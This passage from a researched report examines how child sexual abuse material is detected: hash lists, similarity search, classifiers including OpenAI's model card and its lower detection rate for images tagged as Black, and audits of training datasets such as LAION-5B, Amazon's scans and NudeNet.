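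NCMEC's figures are larger, but they count files that people and companies reported, which may include duplicates, rather than entries on a hash list. Its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated. Companies had marked only about 11,000 files as AI-generated over the same period, so a count based on companies' own labels would be far too low.

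The number of "AI-related" reports is an even less reliable guide. NCMEC received more than 400,000 in 2025. Amazon submitted hundreds of thousands of reports, all for known abuse images that it had found in AI training data by hash matching, according to Bloomberg's reporting, cited in a post from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy. Amazon's reports show that hash matching worked, but they aren't evidence that people generated hundreds of thousands of new images.

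### The case for hashing

Even if hash matching cannot detect new images, its users can defend it because much abuse material consists of old images that people keep sharing. In 2020, Facebook's services submitted more than 20 million of the roughly 21 million reports that NCMEC received. Farid writes that perceptual hashing generated the vast majority of them. Many reports may concern the same few images, but the method is meant to stop repeated sharing. Each blocked copy also spares the victim from being viewed again and a moderator from having to see the image.

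Hash matching also takes little computation. In 2019, Dalins and colleagues calculated most PDQ hashes in about 0.08 seconds each on an ordinary laptop. Searching a longer list takes more work, but with a suitable index, doubling the list's length can add as little as one comparison per search.

Regulators continue to extend the use of hash matching. In May 2026, Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) announced a recommendation that certain sites use it for intimate images shared without consent, including explicit deepfakes. This makes sense for a deepfake that is already spreading, since the victim or a moderator can supply its hash, but it does not help prevent the image's first appearance.

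Google says that hash matching and machine learning together accounted for 99.57% of the content it reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025. This figure does not separate the two methods. It also covers only content Google found, so it does not measure how much either method missed.

Hashing is therefore useful to an image generator mainly for checking uploads and training data. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company checks for known images using hashes from its own child-safety team and from Thorn's library, and runs a classifier on uploads to look for new ones. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial service, describes the same combination, in which the software first looks for a match and sends the image to a classifier if it finds none.

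Smaller companies may struggle to get access to a hash list, and outsiders usually cannot check its entries for mistakes because looking at the underlying images would be illegal. Replacing an outdated hash function is also difficult. Ofcom points out that nobody knows how to convert existing hashes to a new function, so the operator has to recalculate them from the original images, if it still has them.

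### Similarity search

Similarity search can find some pictures that are related to a known image but aren't copies of it. A neural network condenses each picture into a list of features, as an age estimator does with a face. Training makes the features reflect what is in the picture as well as its layout, so two photographs of the same scene from different angles can have similar features even if their perceptual hashes are far apart. The software compares the new picture's features with those of known images and finds the closest matches.

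*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) uses this idea to build a perceptual hash from the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. The hash is meant to trace AI-generated images to a database even after ordinary changes. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched for abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset using nearest-neighbour search, PhotoDNA and classifiers.

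Suppose a network produces only three features, and a known abuse image has the values 9, 2 and 5. Another image from the same series has the values 8, 3 and 5, and a harmless family photograph taken in a similar room has 8, 2 and 3. The straight-line distance from the known image is 1.4 for the other image in the series and 2.2 for the family photograph, so a cut-off of 2 separates them. But if a third image from the series shows the child from a different angle and is 3 away, any cut-off high enough to flag it will also flag the family photograph.

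A new abuse image in an unfamiliar setting might be at a distance of 7 from a known image, farther than thousands of innocent pictures. Similarity search, which still relies on known images, therefore finds some of the new abuse images that hashing misses, but not all. Closeness to a known image also doesn't prove abuse, because the features may reflect the furniture, the lighting or the presence of a child. A perceptual match usually means that someone has already judged the picture, but a person or a classifier trained to recognise abuse still has to judge one that is only similar.

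## Classifiers for abuse images never seen before

François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, describe two ways to build a classifier for images that don't match any list of known abuse images. A developer can train the classifier directly on images that a child-protection body has confirmed as CSAM. Or the developer can avoid abuse material altogether by combining a nudity detector with an age estimator and flagging any image that sets off both, which François and colleagues call a proxy method.

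### What a proxy cannot find

A proxy that combines a nudity detector with a face-based age estimator can flag an abuse image only if the image shows both explicit nudity and the child's face. Suppose that 20 of 100 abuse images hide the child's face, and 15 of the other 80 contain no explicit nudity. Even if both tools were perfect, the proxy would find only 65 of the 100. If each tool caught 90% of those 65 and their misses were independent, the proxy would find about 53.

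A proxy also flags pictures that aren't abuse, such as a photograph of a naked toddler in the bath. In a beach photograph, the nudity detector may respond to an adult sunbather and the age estimator to a clothed child nearby.

Nudity detectors also have uneven error rates. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three widely used detectors and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. The detectors also tended to make mistakes on younger people and on people with lighter skin. Mistakes on younger people are a problem for a proxy because the age estimator will often classify the person in a wrongly flagged picture as a minor. In NIST's test, most age estimators also missed more teenage girls than boys. A proxy may therefore raise false alarms on girls at the nudity step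 and miss abuse of older girls at the age step.

A classifier trained on real abuse images can learn signs that don't depend on a visible face or explicit nudity. François and colleagues write that a safety engineer comparing products usually can't find out which of the two methods a vendor uses.

### Training on images that few people may hold

To train a classifier, a developer needs two labelled sets of pictures, one of abuse images that specialists have verified and one of harmless images. If none of the harmless images showed a child, the model could separate the two sets almost perfectly just by recognising children. The harmless set therefore needs to include ordinary family photographs and legal adult pornography, so that the model learns what distinguishes abuse from both. Training adjusts the model until it gives abuse images high scores and harmless images low ones.

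With access-controlled data, the body that holds the abuse images decides who may run software on them and under what conditions. The developer's engineers may not see the images, which protects them and the victims. But it also makes mistakes harder to diagnose, as Thorn's engineers have found.

Hive, which offers a classifier developed with Thorn, converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers like the features that age estimators use. It then permanently deletes the original and classifies the embedding, returning a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each class. The chance that an image scoring 0.9 for CSAM is abuse also depends on how common abuse is among the images the service checks, so it is not necessarily 90%.

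An image usually becomes part of a case because a person or an existing tool found it. Data from past cases therefore probably includes few of the images that existing tools tend to miss, and no access agreement can fix this. The classifier is trained on few such images, and because the test set also contains few, its measured detection rate may be too high.

### What Thorn and Google have published

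François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen CSAM in April 2026. Thorn's and Google's classifiers made up the overwhelming majority of the third-party products that platforms named in regulatory filings, congressional testimony and transparency reports. Suppliers had little reason to publish error rates because there were few buyers, switching costs were high and test data was illegal to hold.

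Thorn offers its classifier to AI companies for checking training data, uploads and generated pictures. Thorn's *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection* lists Stability AI, Slack and Bluesky among its customers. A weakness in one widely used classifier could affect many services at once, and a company that sends its images to two services with the same classifier does not get two independent checks.

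When Hive began selling the classifier in 2024, its chief executive, Kevin Guo, said that extensive testing had substantially reduced errors but would not share the statistics. Ars Technica's *Child safety org launches AI model* (2024) reports him saying that platforms would not be interested in a classifier whose flags were wrong 99 times out of 100. That rules out a precision of 1%, but the figure could be 5% or 95%, and the remark doesn't show how much the classifier misses.

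Google's Content Safety API returns a review priority for each file instead of a verdict. A higher priority means that the file is more likely to contain CSAM, according to OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*. In the process described in Google's *Better prioritization*, a partner company sends in files, has people review the highest-priority ones first and then acts on what they find.

A ranking suits a team with a queue of uploads and a limited number of reviewers. It is less suitable for an image generator, which has to release or withhold a picture within seconds. The developer must choose a priority level at which to block, and needs to know the detection and false alarm rates at each level to choose well.

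Academic work says more about the two halves of a proxy than about classifiers trained on abuse images.

### OpenAI's model card

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and AI developers now use it widely. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a card for its CSAM image classifier. According to ROOST, this was the first model card for any CSAM classifier. OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations that it has vetted and that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

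NCMEC helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate the classifier, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues add in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that the partnership gave OpenAI access-controlled data from past cases for training and testing.

OpenAI defines its classifier's categories in the card, and the error rate depends on those definitions. A sexualised picture of a clothed child may be CSAM under one definition and only exploitative under another. NCMEC keeps separate hash lists for known CSAM, exploitative content and AI-generated CSAM. A classifier that flags only the first kind will score worse in a test that counts all three.

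The classifier's main signal indicates how likely an image is to be CSAM. A second signal indicates whether the material may be AI-generated, which OpenAI describes as a first for a widely available classifier. This second signal could improve statistics on AI-generated files, since NCMEC's staff have had to label most of these files themselves.

The second signal can also help reviewers decide which images to look at first, because a new photograph may show a child who is still being abused. Relying on it too heavily would be risky, because reviewers might reach a child later if the software mistook the photograph for a generated picture, and because generated pictures can depict real children too. The signal adds little to an output check, where every picture comes from a generator, but it could be useful for uploads and training data.

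OpenAI evaluated the classifier offline and on live uploads. An offline evaluation uses images that specialists have labelled and that the developer has kept out of training. The tester knows which images show abuse and can therefore measure the detection rate directly. The developer must also remove duplicates, because if copies of one picture are in both the training set and the test set, the result partly measures how well the classifier remembers its training images. An evaluation on live uploads uses the images that people send, but nobody knows how many of those show abuse.

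According to ROOST, OpenAI reports results for both photographic and AI-generated material and acknowledges weaker performance on images of the youngest children. Age estimators, by contrast, do best on small children. One possible reason for the weaker performance is that families take many innocent photographs of naked babies, and a classifier that has learned not to flag those may give lower scores to abuse images of infants. If so, an age estimator would not solve the problem, because the uncertainty is about whether the picture shows abuse, not whether it shows a child.

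OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. A developer could run it on individual frames, but the error rate for a whole video would differ from the rate for a single image. If the false alarm rate were 1% per frame and errors were independent, a harmless video of 100 frames would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames are alike and tend to produce the same errors, but only a test on video could establish it.

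### Detection by racial group

Rodriguez and colleagues report from the model card that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. It missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black and 9.7% to 15.5% of the others, so the miss rate for images tagged as Black was about 2.5 to 4 times as high.

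Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between the two rates. A rate of 61.3% requires at least 31 images (19 detected), and a rate of 84.5% requires at least 58 (49 detected). Even with samples that small, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. This calculation treats the images as independent, but abuse images often come in series that show the same child. If a few long series made up much of a sample, its rate could depend on a handful of children.

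The cause is harder to establish. The training data may have contained too few images of Black children, or the test images may have differed in lighting, quality or the children's ages. If a larger share of the images tagged as Black showed infants, the classifier's weakness on the youngest children would explain part of the gap. The Spanish researchers who built an age estimator for police work had the same difficulty because their test groups differed in both age and image quality. Results for each combination of race and age would help separate the effects of race from those of age.

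The racial tags are estimates, and Rodriguez and colleagues object that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. Random tagging errors would usually make the gap between groups look smaller than it is, because they mix the groups. Systematic errors could exaggerate the gap, for example if taggers were more likely to label someone in a dark, blurred picture as Black.

The gap also depends on the cut-off, the score above which the software flags an image. Suppose that scores for abuse images follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, and that the classifier detects 88% of the images in one group and 61.3% in another. The second group's average score is then about 0.9 standard deviations lower. If the developer lowered the cut-off by that amount, the detection rates would rise to about 98% and 88%, and the gap would shrink from 27 percentage points to 10 without any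 change to the classifier itself.

Lowering the cut-off for everyone would cause more false alarms across all groups. A separate, lower cut-off for Black children would avoid some of them, but the service would have to guess the race of everyone in every upload, and would often guess wrong. Better training data is a more promising remedy because it could raise the low scores these children receive.

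A fair comparison of two products would therefore set both to the same false alarm rate before comparing their gaps, and would report false alarms by group. If a classifier gives darker-skinned people lower scores in general, it will miss more abuse of Black children and raise fewer false alarms on their ordinary photographs. That would fit Leu and colleagues' finding that nudity detectors make more mistakes on lighter skin, if those mistakes were mostly false alarms.

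### The comparison on live uploads

In an evaluation of images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Newsroom America also reports that the flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This is the same finding, because catching the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9.

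The improvement saves reviewers considerable work. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, so reviewers would have 480 fewer images to check. But the precision can't be worked out from the ratio alone. It could have risen from 10% to 19%, as in this example, or from 1% to 1.9%.

The comparison also doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed. If the existing tool found half of the abusive images, the new one also found about half, but they may not have found the same ones. If each found 100 and 80 of those were the same, running both would find 120 but would also produce more false alarms.

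Newsroom America doesn't name the existing tool. OpenAI had previously described running Thorn's classifier on uploads, so the tool may have been that classifier or a system that included it. The result is not enough to rank the two products. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) adds that the images came from ChatGPT and that results on other services may differ. A family photo-sharing site, for example, would have far more innocent pictures of children, which are probably the hardest harmless images to classify correctly.

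### What the partners measured

Three companies tried the classifier before its release: fal, which hosts image and video generators for other developers; invideo AI, a video-making service; and SafetyKit, which sells content moderation software. Their results can't be compared directly because each percentage is a share of something different.

| Tester | Result | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|
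| OpenAI, labelled images | 61.3% to 90.3%, depending on racial group | Abuse images that the main signal flagged |
| OpenAI, live uploads | 48% | Reduction in flags compared with the existing tool |
| fal | 72% | High-confidence flags that reviewers confirmed as new CSAM |
| invideo AI | 25% | Flagged cases that led to a ban |
| SafetyKit | 90% | Cases of sexualised drawings or animations of children that the classifier detected |

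The figure from fal is the precision of the classifier's most confident flags only. Suppose a service receives 1,000 new abuse images and the classifier gives 100 high-confidence flags, 72 of them correct. Its precision is 72%, but those flags cover only 7.2% of the new abuse images. The other 28 flagged images aren't necessarily harmless. Some might be known CSAM, which wouldn't count as new, and others might show someone whose age reviewers couldn't determine.

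SafetyKit's figure is a detection rate, so it doesn't account for false alarms, and a tool that flagged every cartoon would score 100%. The result is still notable because face-based age estimators often produce no estimate for drawings. How well it generalizes depends on how SafetyKit assembled its cases. If most of them came from earlier automatic flags, they would be easier to detect than average.

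The ban rate at invideo AI depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier, since a stricter company would ban more users over the same flags. One case may also involve several images, so a quarter of cases is not necessarily a quarter of images.

None of these results contradicts the racial gap. SafetyKit could find 90% of sexualised drawings with a classifier that misses more than a third of the abuse images tagged as Black. fal's reviewers would not see the missed images. The useful numbers for a buyer would be the detection rate and the false alarm rate at one stated cut-off, measured on the same images, for each group and type of image.

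### The dispute over publishing error rates

Companies have several reasons to keep such figures private. François and colleagues consider two objections to publishing them legitimate, one of which is that revealing a classifier's weaknesses may help offenders. They reply that offenders look for weaknesses anyway, and that a service is safer with several layers of defence than with one secret. Their reply is more convincing for overall error rates than for a detailed account of which pictures the classifier gets wrong, and a model card can give the rates without that detail.

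The other objection is that no standard test exists, so the first company to publish imperfect results has no competitor's figures to compare them with. Rodriguez and colleagues add that companies fear criticism and legal liability. A company that reports a 61.3% detection rate for one group risks bad press that a rival avoids by publishing nothing, even if the rival's classifier is worse.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. François and colleagues write that organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them, and that a lack of technical information has halted several programmes in the European Union. A team that doesn't know a tool's error rates can't set a sensible cut-off or estimate how many reviewers it needs.

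Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with making the racial gap visible and argue that it should now find the cause and show improvement. They expect similar gaps in other CSAM classifiers, since researchers have found them for years in text moderation and image filtering. For image filtering, they cite the audit by Leu and colleagues, in which the detectors made more errors on lighter skin. These findings are a good reason to test the other classifiers but don't establish that they have the same gap. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that classifiers trained on other data, such as the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, probably perform differently.

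Some of the card's supporters have a stake in its success. Camille François, an author of both articles, is the founding president of ROOST, whose free review software, Coop, included OpenAI's classifier from its launch. But their case for disclosure doesn't depend on the classifier being good, and they had been making that case for months before the release. Coop now shows a model card for every outside tool it includes and leaves fields blank where the supplier has provided no information.

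François and colleagues propose a closed test server so that products can be compared. A trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF would keep a set of verified images, run the classifiers that developers submit, and report error rates by type of image and demographic group. Developers would not need to possess the images. NIST already tests age estimators in a similar way, and it limits how often developers may submit software, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test.

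A test would be fairer if it used images from several countries' databases. OpenAI trained its classifier on data from NCMEC, so a test set drawn from the same cases might favour it over a product trained on British police data. OpenAI has called for shared, independent tests, and ROOST has begun research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. Rebecca Portnoff, who leads that research, was vice president of data science in 2024 at Thorn, one of the suppliers under comparison. Portnoff therefore knows the technology unusually well, but the past link to Thorn is a good reason to publish the test method in full.

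Buyers can measure part of the problem without waiting for a test server. With consent and data protection, they can run a classifier on ordinary photographs of children and young adults from different groups and count the false alarms. If the supplier provides scores, they can also check whether one group's harmless pictures score consistently lower than another's. Lower scores wouldn't prove that the classifier misses more abuse of that group, but the buyer could then ask the supplier whether it does, since the supplier may have lawful access to the images needed to find out.

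## Audits of training data

Hash lists and classifiers can be used to search the images on which developers train their models, as well as users' uploads. The best-known search of training data examined LAION-5B, a public collection of about 5.85 billion captioned images that the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of this collection. In December 2023 Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that LAION-5B contained links to CSAM.

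### A dataset made of links

Each entry in LAION-5B consists of a picture's web address, a caption, the picture's dimensions and a few automatically generated scores, including one for how likely the picture is to be sexual. The dataset doesn't include the pictures themselves. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the nonprofit downloaded them to measure how well they fitted their captions, then discarded them. Anyone who wants to train a model on the dataset has to download the pictures from the original websites.

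An auditor can only check images that are still online, and usually isn't allowed to look at them. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel explained how his team checked pictures without viewing them. They sent web addresses to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each picture and compared it with the hashes of known abuse images.

The service accepted five requests a second by default. At that rate, checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years, so the team had to choose which part to check.

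### How the search worked

According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), the project began with a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had noticed a caption that seemed to describe child exploitation. PhotoDNA found no known images in the first sample. The team then submitted the entries most likely to show abuse, judging by their captions and LAION's scores, and began to get matches.

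The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that may lawfully examine such images, reviewed the matches. It rejected false matches and noted when it couldn't tell whether someone was a minor. Its review also improved the next step, a similarity search that started from the confirmed images, because any false match left among them would have led the search to more images like it.

LAION distributes a list of features for each picture, so the team could search for similar entries without having the pictures. The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA. The team ran Thorn's classifier on images that PhotoDNA had not matched and sent the addresses of the highest-scoring images to C3P. They also compared the exact fingerprints in the dataset's metadata with a list from NCMEC.

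This combination could find both known and new abuse images, and the outside review makes the confirmed cases trustworthy. The detection rate is unknown, however, because nobody knows how many abuse images the dataset contained.

### What the different counts mean

News reports and later documents give several figures for the same dataset.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3,226 | Entries that Thiel's team suspected were CSAM |
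| 1,008 | Suspected entries that an outside body confirmed as CSAM or likely CSAM |
| 1,679 | "Illegal images", according to one news article |
| 2,236 | Links that LAION removed in 2024, including the 1,008 |

The best-supported figure is 1,008. Some of the other 2,218 suspected entries may also be abuse material, since reviewers could not confirm every case and sometimes could not judge a person's age.

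The figure of 1,679 comes from The Verge's *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), which doesn't define it. Stanford's repository records six changes to the report's entry between 21 and 26 December 2023, so the number may come from an early version. The figure is not a separate finding, and there is little reason to cite it.

Thiel also wrote that anyone who had downloaded the pictures in late 2023 would possess "thousands of illegal images". He inferred this from the suspected entries and the known gaps in the search, rather than by counting confirmed images.

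### Why the count is a lower bound

About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. If dead links had led to abuse images as often as live ones, the confirmed count would have been about 1,440 (1,008 ÷ 0.7). The real count is probably higher, because websites remove abuse images once someone reports them. A developer who downloaded the pictures in 2022 may have received many that an auditor could no longer find.

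Hash lists are also incomplete, and LAION's software sometimes scored images wrongly. The team was less likely to check an abuse image that the software had scored as harmless. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what the team had found, but called this a gut feeling.

LAION (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from its own search, calling 2,236 links a "strict upper bound" and saying that the figure refutes claims of many thousands. The bound covers only material that LAION's partners already knew about in July 2024. LAION compared exact fingerprints, so it could also have missed resized or recompressed copies of known images. Its result is compatible with a larger number of abuse images that no one had yet identified.

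### The 2024 repair

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023 and released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It found links to remove by comparing fingerprints it had calculated in early 2023 with lists from C3P, the IWF and Thiel, so it did not have to open any of the links.

| Source of the list | Fingerprints supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
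| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 links, fewer than the 2,861 total matches because the lists overlapped. The C3P and IWF lists together account for at most 1,147 of the removed links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only the Stanford list. A developer who relied on exact matches to the two charities' lists would have left those links in the dataset.

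About 1,400 of Thiel's fingerprints matched nothing. LAION doesn't explain why, but some of the files may have changed between early 2023 and the Stanford audit.

Broader filters may have removed some of the entries that exact matching missed. LAION also deleted about 65 million entries with both a high score for sexual content and suspicious words in the caption. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out about 176 million entries, or 3% of the original, to remove most sexual images of any kind.

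The repair therefore guarantees only that the new dataset has no entries whose recorded fingerprints matched the lists LAION received by July 2024. The remaining 5.5 billion entries may still include abuse images. The lists grow every year, so someone would have to repeat the comparison to find images that child-protection bodies have identified since then.

The new version reduces the risk from pictures that change after an audit. A website can replace the file at an old address, but a developer who checks each download against LAION's stored fingerprints can reject the replacement.

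### Copies and models that already existed

Cleaning the official version did not change the copies people had already downloaded. LAION urged users to delete the old dataset or switch to the new one, but Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that no central authority can make them do so.

Publishing a corrected version was also risky. If LAION had deleted only the few thousand suspect links, anyone with the old version could have identified them by comparing the two. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries, so the comparison does not reveal which links were suspect. Owners of old copies can still delete everything missing from the new version.

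Models are harder to correct than datasets, because deleting a picture doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Thiel recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safeguards, and estimated that people had built thousands of models from it. Runway later removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal did not affect downloaded copies or other people's adaptations.

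It is not always clear which models used LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Imagen among the generators trained on parts of it. Google told 404 Media that Imagen had never used LAION-5B, and that only an unreleased first research model had used the smaller LAION-400M. Stability AI said it had trained its own models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B and that Runway, not Stability AI, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5.

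### Influence on what a generator can produce

The audit looked for abuse images in the dataset and did not measure their effect on a model. Thiel wrote in the report that the images probably had some influence but did not necessarily add much to a model's ability to combine sexual content with children. The early Stable Diffusion models were also trained on many ordinary pictures of children and many pornographic pictures of adults, so their ability to produce CSAM is not a measure of how much the abuse images contributed.

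The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the abuse images and one without, and compare what they can produce. Hardly anyone could do this lawfully, so researchers still have to infer what the LAION images contributed.

Together, the 3,226 suspected entries make up only about one in 1.8 million entries in the dataset, but Thiel found that some of the same pictures appeared repeatedly. Repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a picture, and could make its output more likely to resemble a particular victim. This concern is plausible, but the audit did not test for it.

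### Amazon's million reports

Thiel's team scanned only LAION-5B for the 2023 report, so other public datasets may have had the same problem, as Fortune (2023) noted. In the largest scan that a company has since disclosed, Amazon checked billions of items from the public web during 2025 before using them to train its models, and flagged 1,098,047 as possible CSAM. It removed all the flagged items from the training data and reported them to NCMEC.

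The reports were a huge increase from 2024, when Amazon and its subsidiaries made 64,195 reports of all kinds, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). NCMEC counted the new reports as AI-related because Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on the reporting form, although they came from hash matching.

Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in a letter of 22 April that human reviewers had confirmed as CSAM only 4,376 of the items the scan flagged. The other 1,093,671 were false positives, and Amazon retracted its reports of them. The scan's precision was therefore about 0.4%.

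Amazon had set the matching threshold low to miss as few abuse images as possible. The false alarm rate may still have been tiny. Amazon gives no exact total for the items it scanned, but if there were five billion, it wrongly flagged about 0.02% of the harmless ones, and confirmed abuse images made up about one in 1.1 million items. Abuse images were so rare that even at this rate, false alarms far outnumbered correct matches.

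A low threshold makes sense for deleting training images, since losing a million harmless pictures from a collection of billions has almost no effect on a developer, but it makes much less sense for automatic reports to a child-protection body. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, relays NCMEC's complaint that the reports included neither the files nor their hashes, and that NCMEC learned of the false positives only about a week before the news broke. Without the files or hashes, NCMEC's staff couldn't have checked the matches themselves or traced where the pictures came from.

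Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images where it had them. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon says it has substantially reduced its false positive rate in 2026, but it doesn't give the new rate. The 4,376 confirmed images are a lower bound, because Amazon was looking for known material. Amazon removed the flagged items before training, so its figures measure the contents of a web collection rather than what its models learned.

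### Ordinary photographs of children

Most pictures of children in training data are ordinary photographs. Creţu and colleagues used hand-labelled samples to estimate that about 7% of the images in CC3M, a captioned web collection, show a child. They estimated 11.9% for a version of LAION-Face, a collection of face pictures, or about 4.1 million of 34.3 million images.

These estimates don't show how many of the children a stranger could identify. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined small parts of LAION-5B and found 170 photographs of Brazilian children, many of whom it could trace from names, places or dates in the captions and web addresses. One caption and the data in its photograph revealed the names of two sisters and the hospital where the younger one was born. In a similar search, the organisation found 190 photographs of Australian children, according to Information Age's *Photos of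 Australian kids used to train AI without consent*.

Each search covered less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries. The researchers looked for children from particular countries instead of sampling at random, so their counts can't be extrapolated to the whole dataset. They did find identifiable children, and the true number in the dataset is almost certainly much higher than the number they found.

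By September 2024 the total had reached 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, according to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024). LAION, which counts links rather than children, received 399 links from Human Rights Watch and removed every one that matched an entry, although it said it could confirm private information in only some of them.

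*Large image datasets* (2020) reported photographs of infants and children in at least 30 categories of ImageNet, an older collection used to train image-recognition software. These photographs were especially common in categories such as "crib" and "bib". ImageNet's creators had labelled the objects, so the children were included largely by accident.

Blurring faces offers only partial protection. DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, and people have downloaded it and related datasets more than two million times. Its download software blurs faces by default, but users can turn this off. Hong and colleagues examined a random 0.1% of the collection and estimated that the blurring missed real faces in at least 100 million images. That estimate covers people of all ages. CommonPool's creators released it for research, and it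 is unclear which commercial models, if any, have used it.

Audits have found identifiable children in training data, with their names and whereabouts exposed. The effects of training on their photographs are less certain. Human Rights Watch argues that pictures of real children help models produce convincing images of other children. It also reports that at least 85 Brazilian girls said classmates had harassed them with sexual deepfakes. The classmates made the deepfakes from the girls' social media photographs, so these cases show that image generators can cause harm, but not that the girls' presence in a training set contributed to it.

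Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which Stable Diffusion and Imagen produced almost identical copies of some training pictures, although LAION disputes that models trained on its data can reproduce personal information word for word. Human Rights Watch doesn't report testing whether models can reproduce the children's photographs it found.

A dataset can harm victims of sexual abuse even if no model learns from it, because every download may create another copy of the abuse images. Lloyd Richardson, C3P's technology director, called the LAION findings "another slap in the face to victims" in CKPG Today's *‘Slap in the face’* (2023). The audits count images but don't measure how those images affect the people shown.

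### Abuse images in data for building detectors

Abuse images can also end up in the data that researchers use to build safeguards. Researchers train nudity detectors on NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult websites. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the centre knew or had identified.

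C3P used image matching and manual review but did not search for previously unknown abuse material, so this count is also a lower bound. It amounts to about one image in 1,000, a far higher share than in LAION-5B. The comparison is loose because C3P counted a wider range of harmful images, but a higher share is expected in a collection of nude pictures from websites that often don't verify age. In one category of explicit image, about twice as many images showed children who were or appeared to be past puberty as showed younger children.

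The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. The site that hosted it received a removal notice, and the images C3P identified are no longer available there, but copies downloaded earlier remain. C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of 50 works reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. Many researchers had therefore relied on the dataset without having the images themselves, and others may have possessed illegal images without knowing it.

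C3P didn't measure whether the contamination made any detector less accurate. The effect on a nudity detector may be small, since an abuse image that contains nudity still helps it learn to recognise nudity. The risk is greater for a CSAM classifier that uses legal adult pornography as harmless training examples. If some of those pictures show minors, the classifier learns to give low scores to images it should flag.

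Contamination can also distort a test of a classifier's false alarm rate. If a tester used 30,000 supposedly harmless adult pictures contaminated at NudeNet's rate, about 29 would be abuse images or other harmful pictures of minors. If the classifier correctly flagged even a few of these, the flags would count as false alarms and the classifier would appear to fail. Matching the collection against hash lists before the test would remove many of the known abuse images, but pictures of unidentified older teenagers would probably remain.

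## Removing images of children from training data

Image generators can combine ordinary pictures of children with sexual pictures of adults, so child-safety groups advise developers to keep the two apart. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the organisation All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, asks developers of open-source models to make "best efforts" to keep children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. It rates the expected impact as "significant", the higher of its two grades.

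Many large developers have since accepted the principle. Portnoff and Simpson (2025) report in *Safety by Design*, a survey of the first year, that companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI have committed to addressing the risk. Stability AI promised to publish its progress every year from 2025 in *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*. But Thorn's shorter review of the same year, *Safety by Design* (2025), concludes that more companies still need a way to deal with models that combine the two.

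### Which half to remove

A developer can separate children from sexual content in training data by removing either one. Runway removes the sexual content, as does Mistral AI, a French company that relies on another firm for image generation. Mistral's classifiers remove all nudity before training, which also spares staff from viewing it, but the company did not disclose how well the classifiers work.

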